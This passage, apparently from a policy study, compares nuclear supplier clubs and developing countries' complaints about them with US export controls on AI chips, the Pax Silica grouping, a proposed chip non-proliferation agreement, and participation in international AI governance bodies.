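Some of the complaints were old and specific. Egypt rejected calls "to impose the conclusion of an additional protocol as a condition" of cooperation on peaceful uses. Such a protocol would mean wider inspections than the NPT requires. Saudi Arabia opposed "agreements outside the [NPT] framework that create obstacles to access by developing countries". Pakistan complained about the NSG's special treatment of India. None of these objections concerned computer chips, and Egypt's delegates had been raising theirs for years before the United States restricted China's access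 to advanced chips.

Egypt's worry also had a current basis. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western governments that works together at NPT meetings, argues that suppliers should require an additional protocol for all new nuclear supplies. The NSG's guidelines now mention the protocol as a condition only for enrichment and reprocessing technology. At the end of 2024, 182 states had full-scope safeguards, and 142 of them also had a protocol in force. If the NSG adopted the Vienna Group's condition, the other 40 would lose access to new supplies of reactors and fuel until they accepted a protocol, though they already meet the full-scope safeguards condition that the NSG set in 1992. To those governments, the NSG would seem to be adding new terms after they had met the original ones.

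China's submission called for a "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory" framework. Those words come almost unchanged from the Non-Aligned Movement's papers on the NPT, and they also appear in the 2024 resolution. China is not a member of the Movement, but using the Movement's language made its proposal easy for members to support.

The suppliers answered that the clubs build confidence between buyer and seller and so make peaceful trade possible. The EU says its controls "are proportionate and targeted and do not hinder legitimate trade". By 2024 several governments had become blunter, naming China as the force behind the resolutions and arguing that the real problem was its policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the Chinese military is supposed to benefit from civilian technology. This is a serious reason for caution about selling to China, but it does not address Egypt's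 objection.

### Who supported China, and why

China's reasons for proposing the resolutions need not be other governments' reasons for supporting them.

Maletta and colleagues report that several governments and commentators think China mainly wanted to discredit American controls on chips and other advanced technology. There is good evidence for this. China had belonged to the NSG since 2004 without starting any such campaign at the UN. In December 2022, five days after the second resolution passed, China opened a dispute with the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over measures on semiconductors. When Guo welcomed the fourth resolution in 2026, he spoke of artificial intelligence, the abuse of export controls and a "technological iron curtain", but not of nuclear reactors or vaccines, at least in the remarks that 万 and 曹 quote.

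China also campaigned for votes. In September 2024 it held a summit in Beijing with 53 African countries. Their joint declaration called the peaceful use of technology "an inalienable right conferred by international law on all countries" and committed the signatories to support the next resolution. Support rose by 11 votes that December. African governments had good reasons to please a large lender and trading partner, and they gave up little by voting for a UN resolution. But even if all 53 kept their promise, about half of the 105 votes came from other countries.

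The lists of co-sponsors help show which governments cared most. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) named 27 governments, and the UN General Assembly's draft text of 2024 lists 28. Twenty are on both lists, including Pakistan, as its long quarrel with the clubs would suggest. India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia and South Africa are on neither, although they have been among the clubs' most persistent critics. Some of them supported the resolution in other ways, so they may just have wanted to keep their distance from a Chinese text. But if resentment of the clubs had driven the initiative, more of these critics would probably have co-sponsored it.

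Sanctions explain part of the support. Six of the 2024 sponsors (Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria and Venezuela) were under American sanctions at the time. Cuba and Iran used the debates to complain about the economic effects of American and European measures. A sanctioned government that votes against "unilateral coercive measures" is defending its own interests, so its vote is weak evidence of what it thinks of the NSG.

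Habitual alliances also matter, especially among opponents. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space by 121 votes to 50, with 7 abstentions, the United Nations reported. In November 2026 a text on AI governance passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). These subjects have little to do with supplier clubs, yet each text drew between 50 and 57 votes against. The opponents may not have been the same governments each time, but the similar numbers suggest that a Western group of roughly this size often votes together. Bloc voting explains the support less well, because the number of supporters varied much more.

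### Votes from inside the clubs

Votes for the resolutions by club members are harder to dismiss, because these states were criticising arrangements in which they have a veto. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa belong to the NSG and voted in favour all three times. Mexico, also a member, abstained.

Russia and Belarus had a grievance over the sanctions against them. South Africa had a longer record of objecting from within, including over the additional protocol, and it regularly asks at NPT meetings for a better balance between non-proliferation and access to technology. Its votes fit that record, and it would probably have cast them without encouragement from China.

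Argentina and Brazil have held very similar positions on nuclear controls. They resisted the additional protocol together, and each country, when it recently chaired the NSG, spoke of weighing security against the effect on other countries' industrial development. Both abstained in 2022, but in 2024 Brazil voted in favour and Argentina voted against.

Domestic politics, rather than anything the NSG did in those two years, explains why Argentina and Brazil voted differently. President Javier Milei took office in December 2023 and aligned Argentina closely with the United States. In 2025, Argentina, Israel and the United States were the only countries to vote against a resolution for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, while 173 voted for it. Argentina's vote on peaceful uses therefore seems to reflect mostly its alignment with the United States. Brazil's vote may likewise partly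 reflect its relations with China and other developing countries, but Brazil has long complained about conditions on nuclear cooperation, so sincere agreement is also plausible.

India abstained each time. By 2021 it belonged to three of the four clubs and was trying to join the fourth. It has not withdrawn its old criticism of the clubs but no longer has much use for it, which is consistent with abstaining. It also did not want to give China a diplomatic success.

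Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates voted in favour every time, although all have told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they follow the NSG's guidelines. Jordan and Namibia have also applied to join the NSG. A government can evidently accept the need for export controls, apply the clubs' rules and still object to how the clubs work. This is a fairly clear case of the legitimacy gap, because these states follow the NSG's rules without fully accepting the NSG itself.

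China's campaign probably explains why the resolution came in 2021 and not earlier, and alliances explain most of the opposition. Developing countries' old grievance explains why China could expect them to support a text about export controls. It is impossible to tell from a vote how much this grievance influenced each supporter.

### Do the clubs withhold peaceful technology?

The resolutions treat undue restriction as a fact. Governments can believe this sincerely and be wrong, so the claim needs its own evidence.

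The best public figure is still the EU's 813 refusals in 2022, worth 0.04 per cent of its exports of goods. That percentage is too low for a fair test because the total includes all the goods the EU exports, most of which never needed a licence. The share of applications refused would be more informative. Even so, the refused sales came to about a billion euros, or over a million each on average, given that the EU exported roughly 2.6 trillion euros of goods that year.

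The total of 813 also covers every kind of dual-use item, so nobody can tell how many refusals concerned nuclear goods. The total does not show which countries' buyers were refused. It would support the suppliers if most of those buyers were in a few countries with weapons programmes, and the critics if a good share were in countries that have joined all the treaties and kept to them. The European Commission began publishing more detail on the types and destinations of approved trade in January 2025, but it still does not break down refusals by control list category.

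For nuclear goods, the only evidence is the NSG's own statement that its members have refused few NPT parties. Argentina, which submitted the latest version in 2022 as the group's chair, added that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes that inspectors could not see. If this is accurate, the countries with the best legal claim to nuclear technology have seldom been refused, as the 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards should ensure. But the statement includes no figure for refusals, and no outsider can check the claim.

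A count of refusals also leaves out anyone who did not apply. An NPT member without an additional protocol or an approved regional arrangement might want to buy an enrichment plant, but not ask because the NSG's guidelines say suppliers should not sell it one. The statistics then record no refusal, even though the restriction is complete. Similarly, a firm may drop an order when officials tell it informally that a licence is unlikely, or a laboratory may give up after waiting a year for an answer. Delay can harm a project with a fixed budget as much as refusal, but neither the EU total nor the NSG's statement includes it.

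Research that traces the success or failure of nuclear power programmes mainly to domestic causes gives some support to the suppliers' position. Maletta and colleagues cite four such studies, one of which compared 166 countries. A country that cannot finance a reactor cannot blame the NSG for its lack of one. But a study that did not set out to measure the effect of export controls cannot rule it out, and power reactors are the technology that suppliers are keenest to sell. The findings provide little evidence about enrichment and none about rocket engines or fermenters.

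Trade data also show a positive correlation between adopting export controls and later high-technology imports and exports, and officials in some of the adopting countries report that this trade has grown. Suppliers take this as a sign that controls build trust. They may be right, but countries with a growing high-technology trade also have more reason to adopt controls and more staff to run them. If suppliers prefer to sell to countries with controls, that preference would also explain part of the correlation.

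Much peaceful cooperation does go ahead. The United States has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, and the IAEA provides technical help in fields such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and water management. The European Atomic Energy Community has agreements with eight countries, all of them NSG members except Uzbekistan. That may only be because countries with a nuclear industry tend both to join the group and to want such agreements. To countries outside the group, the benefits could still seem to go mainly to members.

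There is still no sign of a general blockade, but the evidence is too limited to rule out that suppliers have unduly withheld particular technologies or refused particular buyers. The suppliers hold the records that could settle the matter, so they are partly responsible for the critics' claim remaining untested.

### How the lists became everyone's law

Unlike the General Assembly's texts, Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is binding. It requires every state to have "appropriate controls" over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But it does not specify which valves or furnaces to control, so many governments have copied the clubs' lists.

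By 2015, 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists, and at least 31 of them were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Fifteen countries that the group had been advising had fully aligned their systems with its guidelines.

In Resolution 1540, the Security Council, with 15 members voting, required states to control exports, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) supplied the content of those controls. A state that adheres to the NSG guidelines at least chooses to follow them. A small state that copies them to comply with the resolution is formally free to do otherwise, but it can hardly use that freedom in practice.

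The suppliers argue that everyone gains from the arrangement. Their experts review the lists every year, and the group publishes a short explanation of each change. Maletta and colleagues argue that a UN body would be less effective. It would presumably also work by consensus, but with four times as many governments, so agreeing on technical changes would take longer. If it dropped consensus, outvoted governments would be less likely to apply its decisions, and controls would differ more between countries.

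This seems right about the technical work, which is tedious and needs specialists, but it is less convincing as a reason for keeping others out of the discussion. Many national regulators write rules with a small expert staff and still publish a draft, invite comments and explain why they rejected some of them. A supplier club could do the same without giving outsiders a vote or revealing intelligence about smugglers.

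### The nuclear treaty's review conferences

The same argument returns every few years when the NPT's parties meet to review the treaty. At the August 2022 conference, they disagreed deeply about the balance between peaceful uses, export controls and stricter inspections. The conference ended without a final document because Russia rejected the draft over a separate issue, its passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied.

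During that conference, five supplier countries (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States) tried to partly address the complaint by starting the Sustained Dialogue on Peaceful Uses. It brings officials together with companies and development agencies to find new uses for nuclear technology in poorer countries. Developing countries had been asking for more help, including steady money for the IAEA's programme, but the dialogue came with no new fund, so it was probably less than they had hoped for.

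Both sides repeated their positions in the preparations for the next conference, held in 2026. In a June 2024 paper, the Non-Aligned Movement asked for the "elimination of constraints inconsistent with the requirements of the Treaty" and criticised "politically motivated" restrictions on developing countries. The Vienna Group had repeated its demand for an additional protocol in its own paper a month earlier. China warned in the same meetings that governments were using export controls as a geopolitical tool. In March 2025, the EU agreed to pay for regional meetings before the conference, which could cover access to peaceful nuclear technology. At the conference, the NSG and the Zangger Committee again presented their work to the member states, most of which belong to neither group.

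### Proposals for reform

The NSG is more open than it was in 1978. Its website has its guidelines and lists, contact details for each member's export control office, and explanatory material in five of the six UN languages and in German. The chair visits applicants, other suppliers and interested governments every year. Until 2014 the group also held occasional meetings for many non-members at once, and it is now trying to revive them.

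But this openness requires members to agree on what to publish. Since 2022 they have several times failed to agree even on the routine public statement after their yearly meeting, so some chairs have instead posted information on the chair's page of the group's website. A country that follows the group's rules may therefore learn less about its decisions in the years when members are most divided.

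Maletta and colleagues suggest several improvements:

- The NSG should publish regular reports on its work and on what its technical groups have been doing.
- It should hold meetings where non-members can question and comment on particular entries in the lists.
- Club chairs should take a more active part in meetings of the weapons treaties.
- Governments should publish more about how they apply their controls.
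- Researchers or governments should study individual cooperation projects to see whether export controls helped or hindered them.

These steps would require little of the suppliers. Publishing data on refusals and delays would be the most useful, since it could show that the complaint is exaggerated or where it is justified. Letting outsiders comment on list entries would give them a hearing but not the share in the decision that the Non-Aligned Movement has asked for since long before China took up the subject.

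The same paper also recommends that governments separate the complaints that China's resolutions combine and take each to the proper body. China could pursue its dispute over chips at the WTO. Concerns about the humanitarian effects of sanctions could go to the process under Security Council Resolution 2664, which exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. Criticism of the NSG could go to the NSG itself.

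Separating the issues would make discussions clearer, but the alternative channels are not very good. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case undecided. Resolution 2664 applies to UN sanctions, whereas Cuba and Iran complain mostly about American and European ones. A government with a grievance about trade or sanctions therefore has little reason to give up the one forum where it can be sure of a majority.

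The paper also argues that much of the criticism should go to individual governments, since each decides on its own licences. But members notify one another of refusals, so a buyer turned down by one has a harder time with the other 47 and finds it difficult to distinguish the group from its members.

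## Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone and outside the four supplier clubs, wrote the chip controls that China attacks at the United Nations. It later persuaded a few producer states to match parts of them. Buyers had no more say than the nuclear suppliers' customers had in 1975, and this time most club members had no say either.

AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them to train an AI model, and use more to run it for customers.

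### A national rule and two allies

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell China the fastest AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. It would normally refuse these licences. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits, because the American company Nvidia had designed a chip for China that fell just below them. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, through which chips might reach China.

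The rules score a chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, the strictest controls have started at 4,800 for most chips.

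The founders of the nuclear club needed one another because any of them could have filled the orders that another refused. The United States could do much more by itself to control chips. American companies design the leading AI chips, and BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, which includes nearly all advanced chips. When a factory in Taiwan makes such a chip for a buyer in a listed country, the seller needs American permission.

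Export controls on chipmaking tools involved other governments because the United States did not make all of the tools. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but never published its text. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment. In September the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced machines in ASML's previous generation. It had kept the newest machines out of China since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules.

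Belfield attributes the producers' cooperation to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to their alliances with the United States. The three governments that control chip exports publish their national lists, but they have no common body that an outsider could question or apply to join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had an agreed text and a chairman even in the years when it was secret.

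### The deadlock at Wassenaar

The natural place for such controls was the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use electronics and already listed ASML's newest machines. But Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, other governments have accused it of blocking updates to the lists, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which classifies this as non-compliance. That seems too strong, since a member of a consensus body breaks no rule by withholding its consent.

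Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have since adopted controls outside it. In September 2024 the United States imposed export controls on quantum computers and additional chipmaking tools, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. The result resembles a Wassenaar update without Russia, except that governments outside this smaller group had no part in the discussions.

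Russia's veto is probably only part of the explanation. Under its founding document, the Wassenaar Arrangement will not be directed against any state, which makes it poorly suited to a control aimed at China. Several of its members also trade heavily with China and might have objected. Richard Speier had defended informal clubs as quicker than treaties, but by 2022 Wassenaar had become too slow for the United States.

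### Three tiers of access

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule also added a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which someone would need to copy it.

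The rule exempted 18 allies from its limits, capped exports to about 120 other countries and barred exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The capped tier included India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and every African country except the few under an American arms embargo, such as Libya and Sudan, which were in the barred tier.

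The cap for each country was 790 million units of processing performance up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. There were ways round it:

- Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count.
- A government that signed an agreement with the United States on technology security could double its country's cap.
- A company based in one of the 18 allied countries could win approval as a trusted operator and build in capped countries, but could keep no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in any one of them.

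The third route let an American cloud company build data centres in Brazil on easier terms than a Brazilian company could. A foreign company would have controlled any data centre built this way.

The tiers had little to do with membership of the older clubs. Poland, Switzerland and Argentina belong to all four clubs and were capped, while Taiwan belongs to none and was exempt. India had spent a decade getting into three of the clubs but was still not in the top tier. BIS gave general reasons for its choice of allies, such as good export controls and a low risk that chips would be diverted, but published no test that a capped country could pass to join them.

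The cap would have hurt some countries more than others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey which found that the large public cloud providers had data centres in only 39 countries, and AI chips in only 30. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A limit of 50,000 H100s was a real obstacle for the UAE, which was planning some of the largest data centres in the world. Most African countries were likely to buy far fewer than that by 2027, so they had more reason to mind the ranking than the limit.

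### Withdrawal and private deals

The Trump administration never enforced the tiers. Two days before the May deadline, BIS told its officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The law firm attributes the change partly to protests from industry and American partners and allies. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, although many accounts, including one by the Carnegie Endowment, say that the government rescinded it in May 2025.

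In the meantime the administration negotiated with buyers one at a time. On a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, President Donald Trump announced plans for a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. A month later Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip faster than the controls allowed, to approved customers in China, and that the US government would receive a quarter of the proceeds.

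The deals improved on the cap for the Gulf states but were probably worse as a system for poorer countries. The tiers were unequal, but any government could look up what it was entitled to. A negotiated licence depends on what the buyer can offer, and the Gulf states could offer large investments in the United States. The sale to China also weakened the argument that security alone determined who got chips.

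### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the replacement rule on 15 November 2026. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and formally removes most of the tier system, including the control on model weights. It also restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and extends them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

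One of the three restored groups is "D:4", the US list of countries of missile technology concern, which has long included Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. These Gulf states therefore need licences for AI chips partly because of a list that officials drew up to control missile technology.

If a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor, the seller needs a licence because Malaysia is on the list. If an American company builds next door, the seller generally doesn't need that licence and only has to report the sale. But a seller also needs a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world, even in Germany, if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of performance, about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

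The table compares the tiers with the present rule for an ordinary local buyer that has no customers in embargoed countries.

| Buyer's country | Tiers of January 2025 (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Exempt from caps | No licence needed |
| India | Capped | No licence needed |
| Kenya | Capped | No licence needed |
| Brazil | Capped | Licence needed |
| United Arab Emirates | Capped | Licence needed |
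| China | Barred | Licence needed |

India and most of Africa are better off than under the tiers, and Brazil has dropped behind them. BIS justifies the five additions by the risk of chips being diverted, which is real. Gomes mentions one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Still, Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the choice of countries raises questions. Exempting companies by nationality is also a crude way to measure risk, since an American operator can have Chinese customers. The worldwide condition on remote access deals with that risk more directly.

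BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, including from foreign governments and companies. The supplier clubs have never given outsiders this opportunity. But BIS asked for comments only when the rule was about to take effect, and it does not have to act on them.

### Pax Silica

Alongside its export controls, the United States has built a grouping that offers access. Seven countries launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The tier system had capped exports to Singapore and Israel. The European Union signed on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August, Pax Silica had 25 signatories, and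 a looser statement on spreading the benefits of AI had 35.

*PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, stresses practical projects and says "there's no ceiling to technology". Writing about India's entry, the Carnegie Endowment called the approach a "volte-face" from the tiers because it promises trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Carnegie also noted that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements "yet".

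By that description, Pax Silica is not a supplier club, because its members do not coordinate export controls. It has moved slightly closer to being one. On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The signatories were the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE, with no African or Latin American country among them. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but it is unclear how much of this Congress has approved.

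The State Department also wants a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama, that would speed up shipments by approved companies. Bureaucracy Times asks how a company left off the approved list could get an error corrected. Buyers refused under the nuclear guidelines also have difficulty getting errors corrected.

Signing a declaration about trusted partners evidently does not exempt a country from BIS licence requirements for AI chips. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day that BIS released the rule requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore. Qatar and the UAE also signed and still need licences.

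### How governments outside the top tier responded

The European Union, whose members the rule had split between tiers, made the most direct official protest. Two members of the European Commission immediately expressed concern about the limits on some member states and said that European purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. India bargained with the United States instead. In February 2025, a month after the rule appeared, it agreed with Trump to draw up a joint plan for building American AI infrastructure in India, and a year later it joined Pax Silica.

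To show that it could be trusted, Malaysia began requiring companies in July 2025 to give it 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping American AI chips. BIS imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia anyway 16 months later. Singapore first responded to the same rule by reviewing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

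These governments spoke of trade, investment and their own security, and did not mention the nuclear or missile clubs. Their silence is only weak evidence that the history doesn't matter to them. A trade ministry responding to a new licensing rule within days has little reason to bring up the events of 1974. The EU's complaint is not evidence of how developing countries remember the clubs, since nearly all EU member states belong to them. India, which has the longest history of being refused technology, was by then being offered access and had good reason not to raise past refusals.

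*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration's ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Developing countries have made similar complaints about the nuclear suppliers for decades, but this one comes from China, the main target of the controls.

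Some opposition has come from people who object to being included, even though inclusion can give their government access to technology. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### A Non-Proliferation Treaty for chips

The "Secure Chips Agreement", which the Cambridge researcher Belfield wrote in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, is the proposal that borrows most openly from the nuclear system. He calls it an NPT for AI. Just as the NPT makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an International AI Agency had found to comply with its safety standards.

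The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Producers give each advanced chip a unique identity and record every sale in a registry. Reports from six large companies would be enough to start.
2. Auditors check at random that the chips are where the registry places them, and the last recorded holder answers for any that are missing.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips, such as a check on their location or a need for regular electronic approval, without which they stop working.
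4. Members withhold the chips from countries that do not take part in the new agency.

Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies are involved. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. He counts on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the producers. Advanced chips are also hard to stockpile, because a new generation makes the old one uncompetitive within a few years, so buyers have to keep buying new ones.

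A country without chip production could buy chips if it regulated its AI developers and passed the agency's checks, and a country that failed could qualify later. That is better than the present American rule, under which Malaysia has no stated way to come off the list. Belfield points out that it would be an improvement even for China, which has no such route under the existing controls. Like the IAEA, the new agency would also have a duty to promote research and share benefits.

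He concedes that critics may see the same "unfair divide" as in the NPT between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not, and that Saudi Arabia or the UAE could resent the limits. He replies that the chip controls already affect the whole world and will continue for the foreseeable future, so a conditional right to buy is better than what outsiders have now. This is a fair defence by Buchanan and Keohane's test of feasible alternatives.

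The Secure Chips Agreement still offers less in return than the NPT of 1968, because it copies that treaty's condition on exports but has no equivalent of its promises on peaceful technology and disarmament. The countries that train the most powerful systems would keep training them. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train such systems together in a joint project, and the allies he names do not include India or Brazil. He expects the agency to begin among American allies, probably without China.

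Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes mainly about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative deepens dependence on foreign providers and pushes users towards smuggled chips and unmonitored services. By one estimate he cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. He doesn't reject control in principle, and wants a multilateral body with functions like the IAEA's.

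His evidence for displacement is suggestive at best, since smuggling shows that some buyers evade controls but not that the controls fail overall. His stronger point is about who controls the alternative. The Secure Chips Agreement would answer it only if importing countries had a real share in running the agency. The IAEA provides a model. Wasil and colleagues explain that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that the IAEA's whole membership elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. Belfield does not set out comparable voting rules.

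The design of the chips could strengthen or weaken developing countries' trust. One feature he describes would block a large training run until several parties approved it. If importing countries were among those parties, they could veto the most dangerous projects, including American ones. If only the producers controlled approval, a supplier could switch off a customer's data centre from abroad, which no nuclear supplier can do to a reactor it has sold.

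### Where the nuclear model fails

A reactor pump or a fuel reprocessing plant has few uses outside the nuclear industry, so the NPT could rely on the words "especially designed or prepared". AI chips are harder to separate by use, because the same chips that help train a model able to assist with weapons also run hospital software and bank fraud checks. Belfield replies that the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, which answers the concern that it would ration laptops. But even those few chips do nearly all their work for civilian purposes. A country refused them loses much more than a country refused an enrichment plant, and the loss grows as its economy depends more on AI.

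Inspection is also harder, because the IAEA can weigh uranium and has a figure for how much of it a bomb requires, but there is no agreed amount of computing power at which a model becomes dangerous. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 technical means of monitoring or limiting AI chips and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites one estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, an agency would have to rely largely on what companies and governments reported, and suppliers would be tempted to judge for themselves who complied, as the Australia Group's members reserved the right to do in 1992.

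Ansari adds that production may not stay concentrated for as long as this takes. Suppliers who expect it to spread will want to act while they still have leverage, but negotiating with importing countries takes time.

Refusing to supply AI chips can also have less effect than refusing to supply nuclear technology. Gomes notes that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A country without advanced chips can download a smaller model and run it on ordinary servers, whereas a reactor has to be physically built. Excluded countries therefore lose less, although they still depend on someone else to train the models. This also weakens the argument that withholding chips improves safety.

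No treaty promises anyone access to AI chips. World Trade Organization rules generally restrict export bans but make an exception for essential security. General Assembly resolutions declare a right to peaceful technology, but they are not binding. Malaysia could cite Article IV of the NPT when suppliers refused it nuclear goods, but it has nothing similar to cite when BIS refuses it chips. No treaty promised India and Brazil the rocket engines they wanted, either. Suppliers therefore break no promise when they refuse to sell chips, and the buyers have never agreed to limit what they do with AI.

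## Who gets a seat in international AI governance

Chip controls affect who can buy the hardware for advanced AI. Governments have also created several bodies to discuss how developers should test AI models and manage their risks. These bodies do not license exports, so a country outside them loses influence over rules rather than access to technology such as reactors or rocket engines. The rules could still affect access later. For example, Belfield's proposed chip agreement would let a country buy advanced chips only if it passed safety checks.

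Some of the bodies consist of invited or like-minded governments, and others are open to every UN member. The table lists the main ones.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | The G7, with about 50 governments in a looser group of supporters | Set voluntary standards for AI developers | A code of conduct and a reporting scheme for companies |
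| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Compare and improve methods of testing models | Joint tests, one of them in ten languages |
| Paris Call (2026) | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | Record voluntary commitments | A declaration, with a shared repository of test methods promised |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation (2026) | 29 founding countries, led by China | Organise cooperation and training | A Chinese pledge of 5,000 training places over five years |
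| UN scientific panel on AI (2025) | 40 experts serving as individuals | Assess evidence without prescribing policy | An annual report |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | All 193 UN members, with companies and civil society | Discuss policy | Yearly meetings and a summary by the chairs |

Neither the Western-led groups nor the two UN bodies can compel a government or a company to do anything. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines were not binding either, but its members could enforce them by refusing to sell. The AI bodies have no comparable means of enforcement yet.

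The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. A year earlier, a UN advisory body had proposed a dialogue that would meet twice a year and a panel that would also publish quarterly digests and urgent reports on new risks. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members over American objections. The panel has 40 experts, so at least 153 countries have no national on it. Those countries did have a vote on its membership, which importing countries never had in the supplier clubs.

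### The 118 countries

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), presents the figure as evidence that whole parts of the world have been left out of international discussions of AI.

 The advisory body took a sample of seven AI initiatives from outside the United Nations:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
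- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023), from the first AI safety summit
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024), from the second

Of the 193 UN members, 118 were party to none of the seven initiatives, and only the G7 countries were party to all of them. A country counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text itself; membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None was in the Western group.

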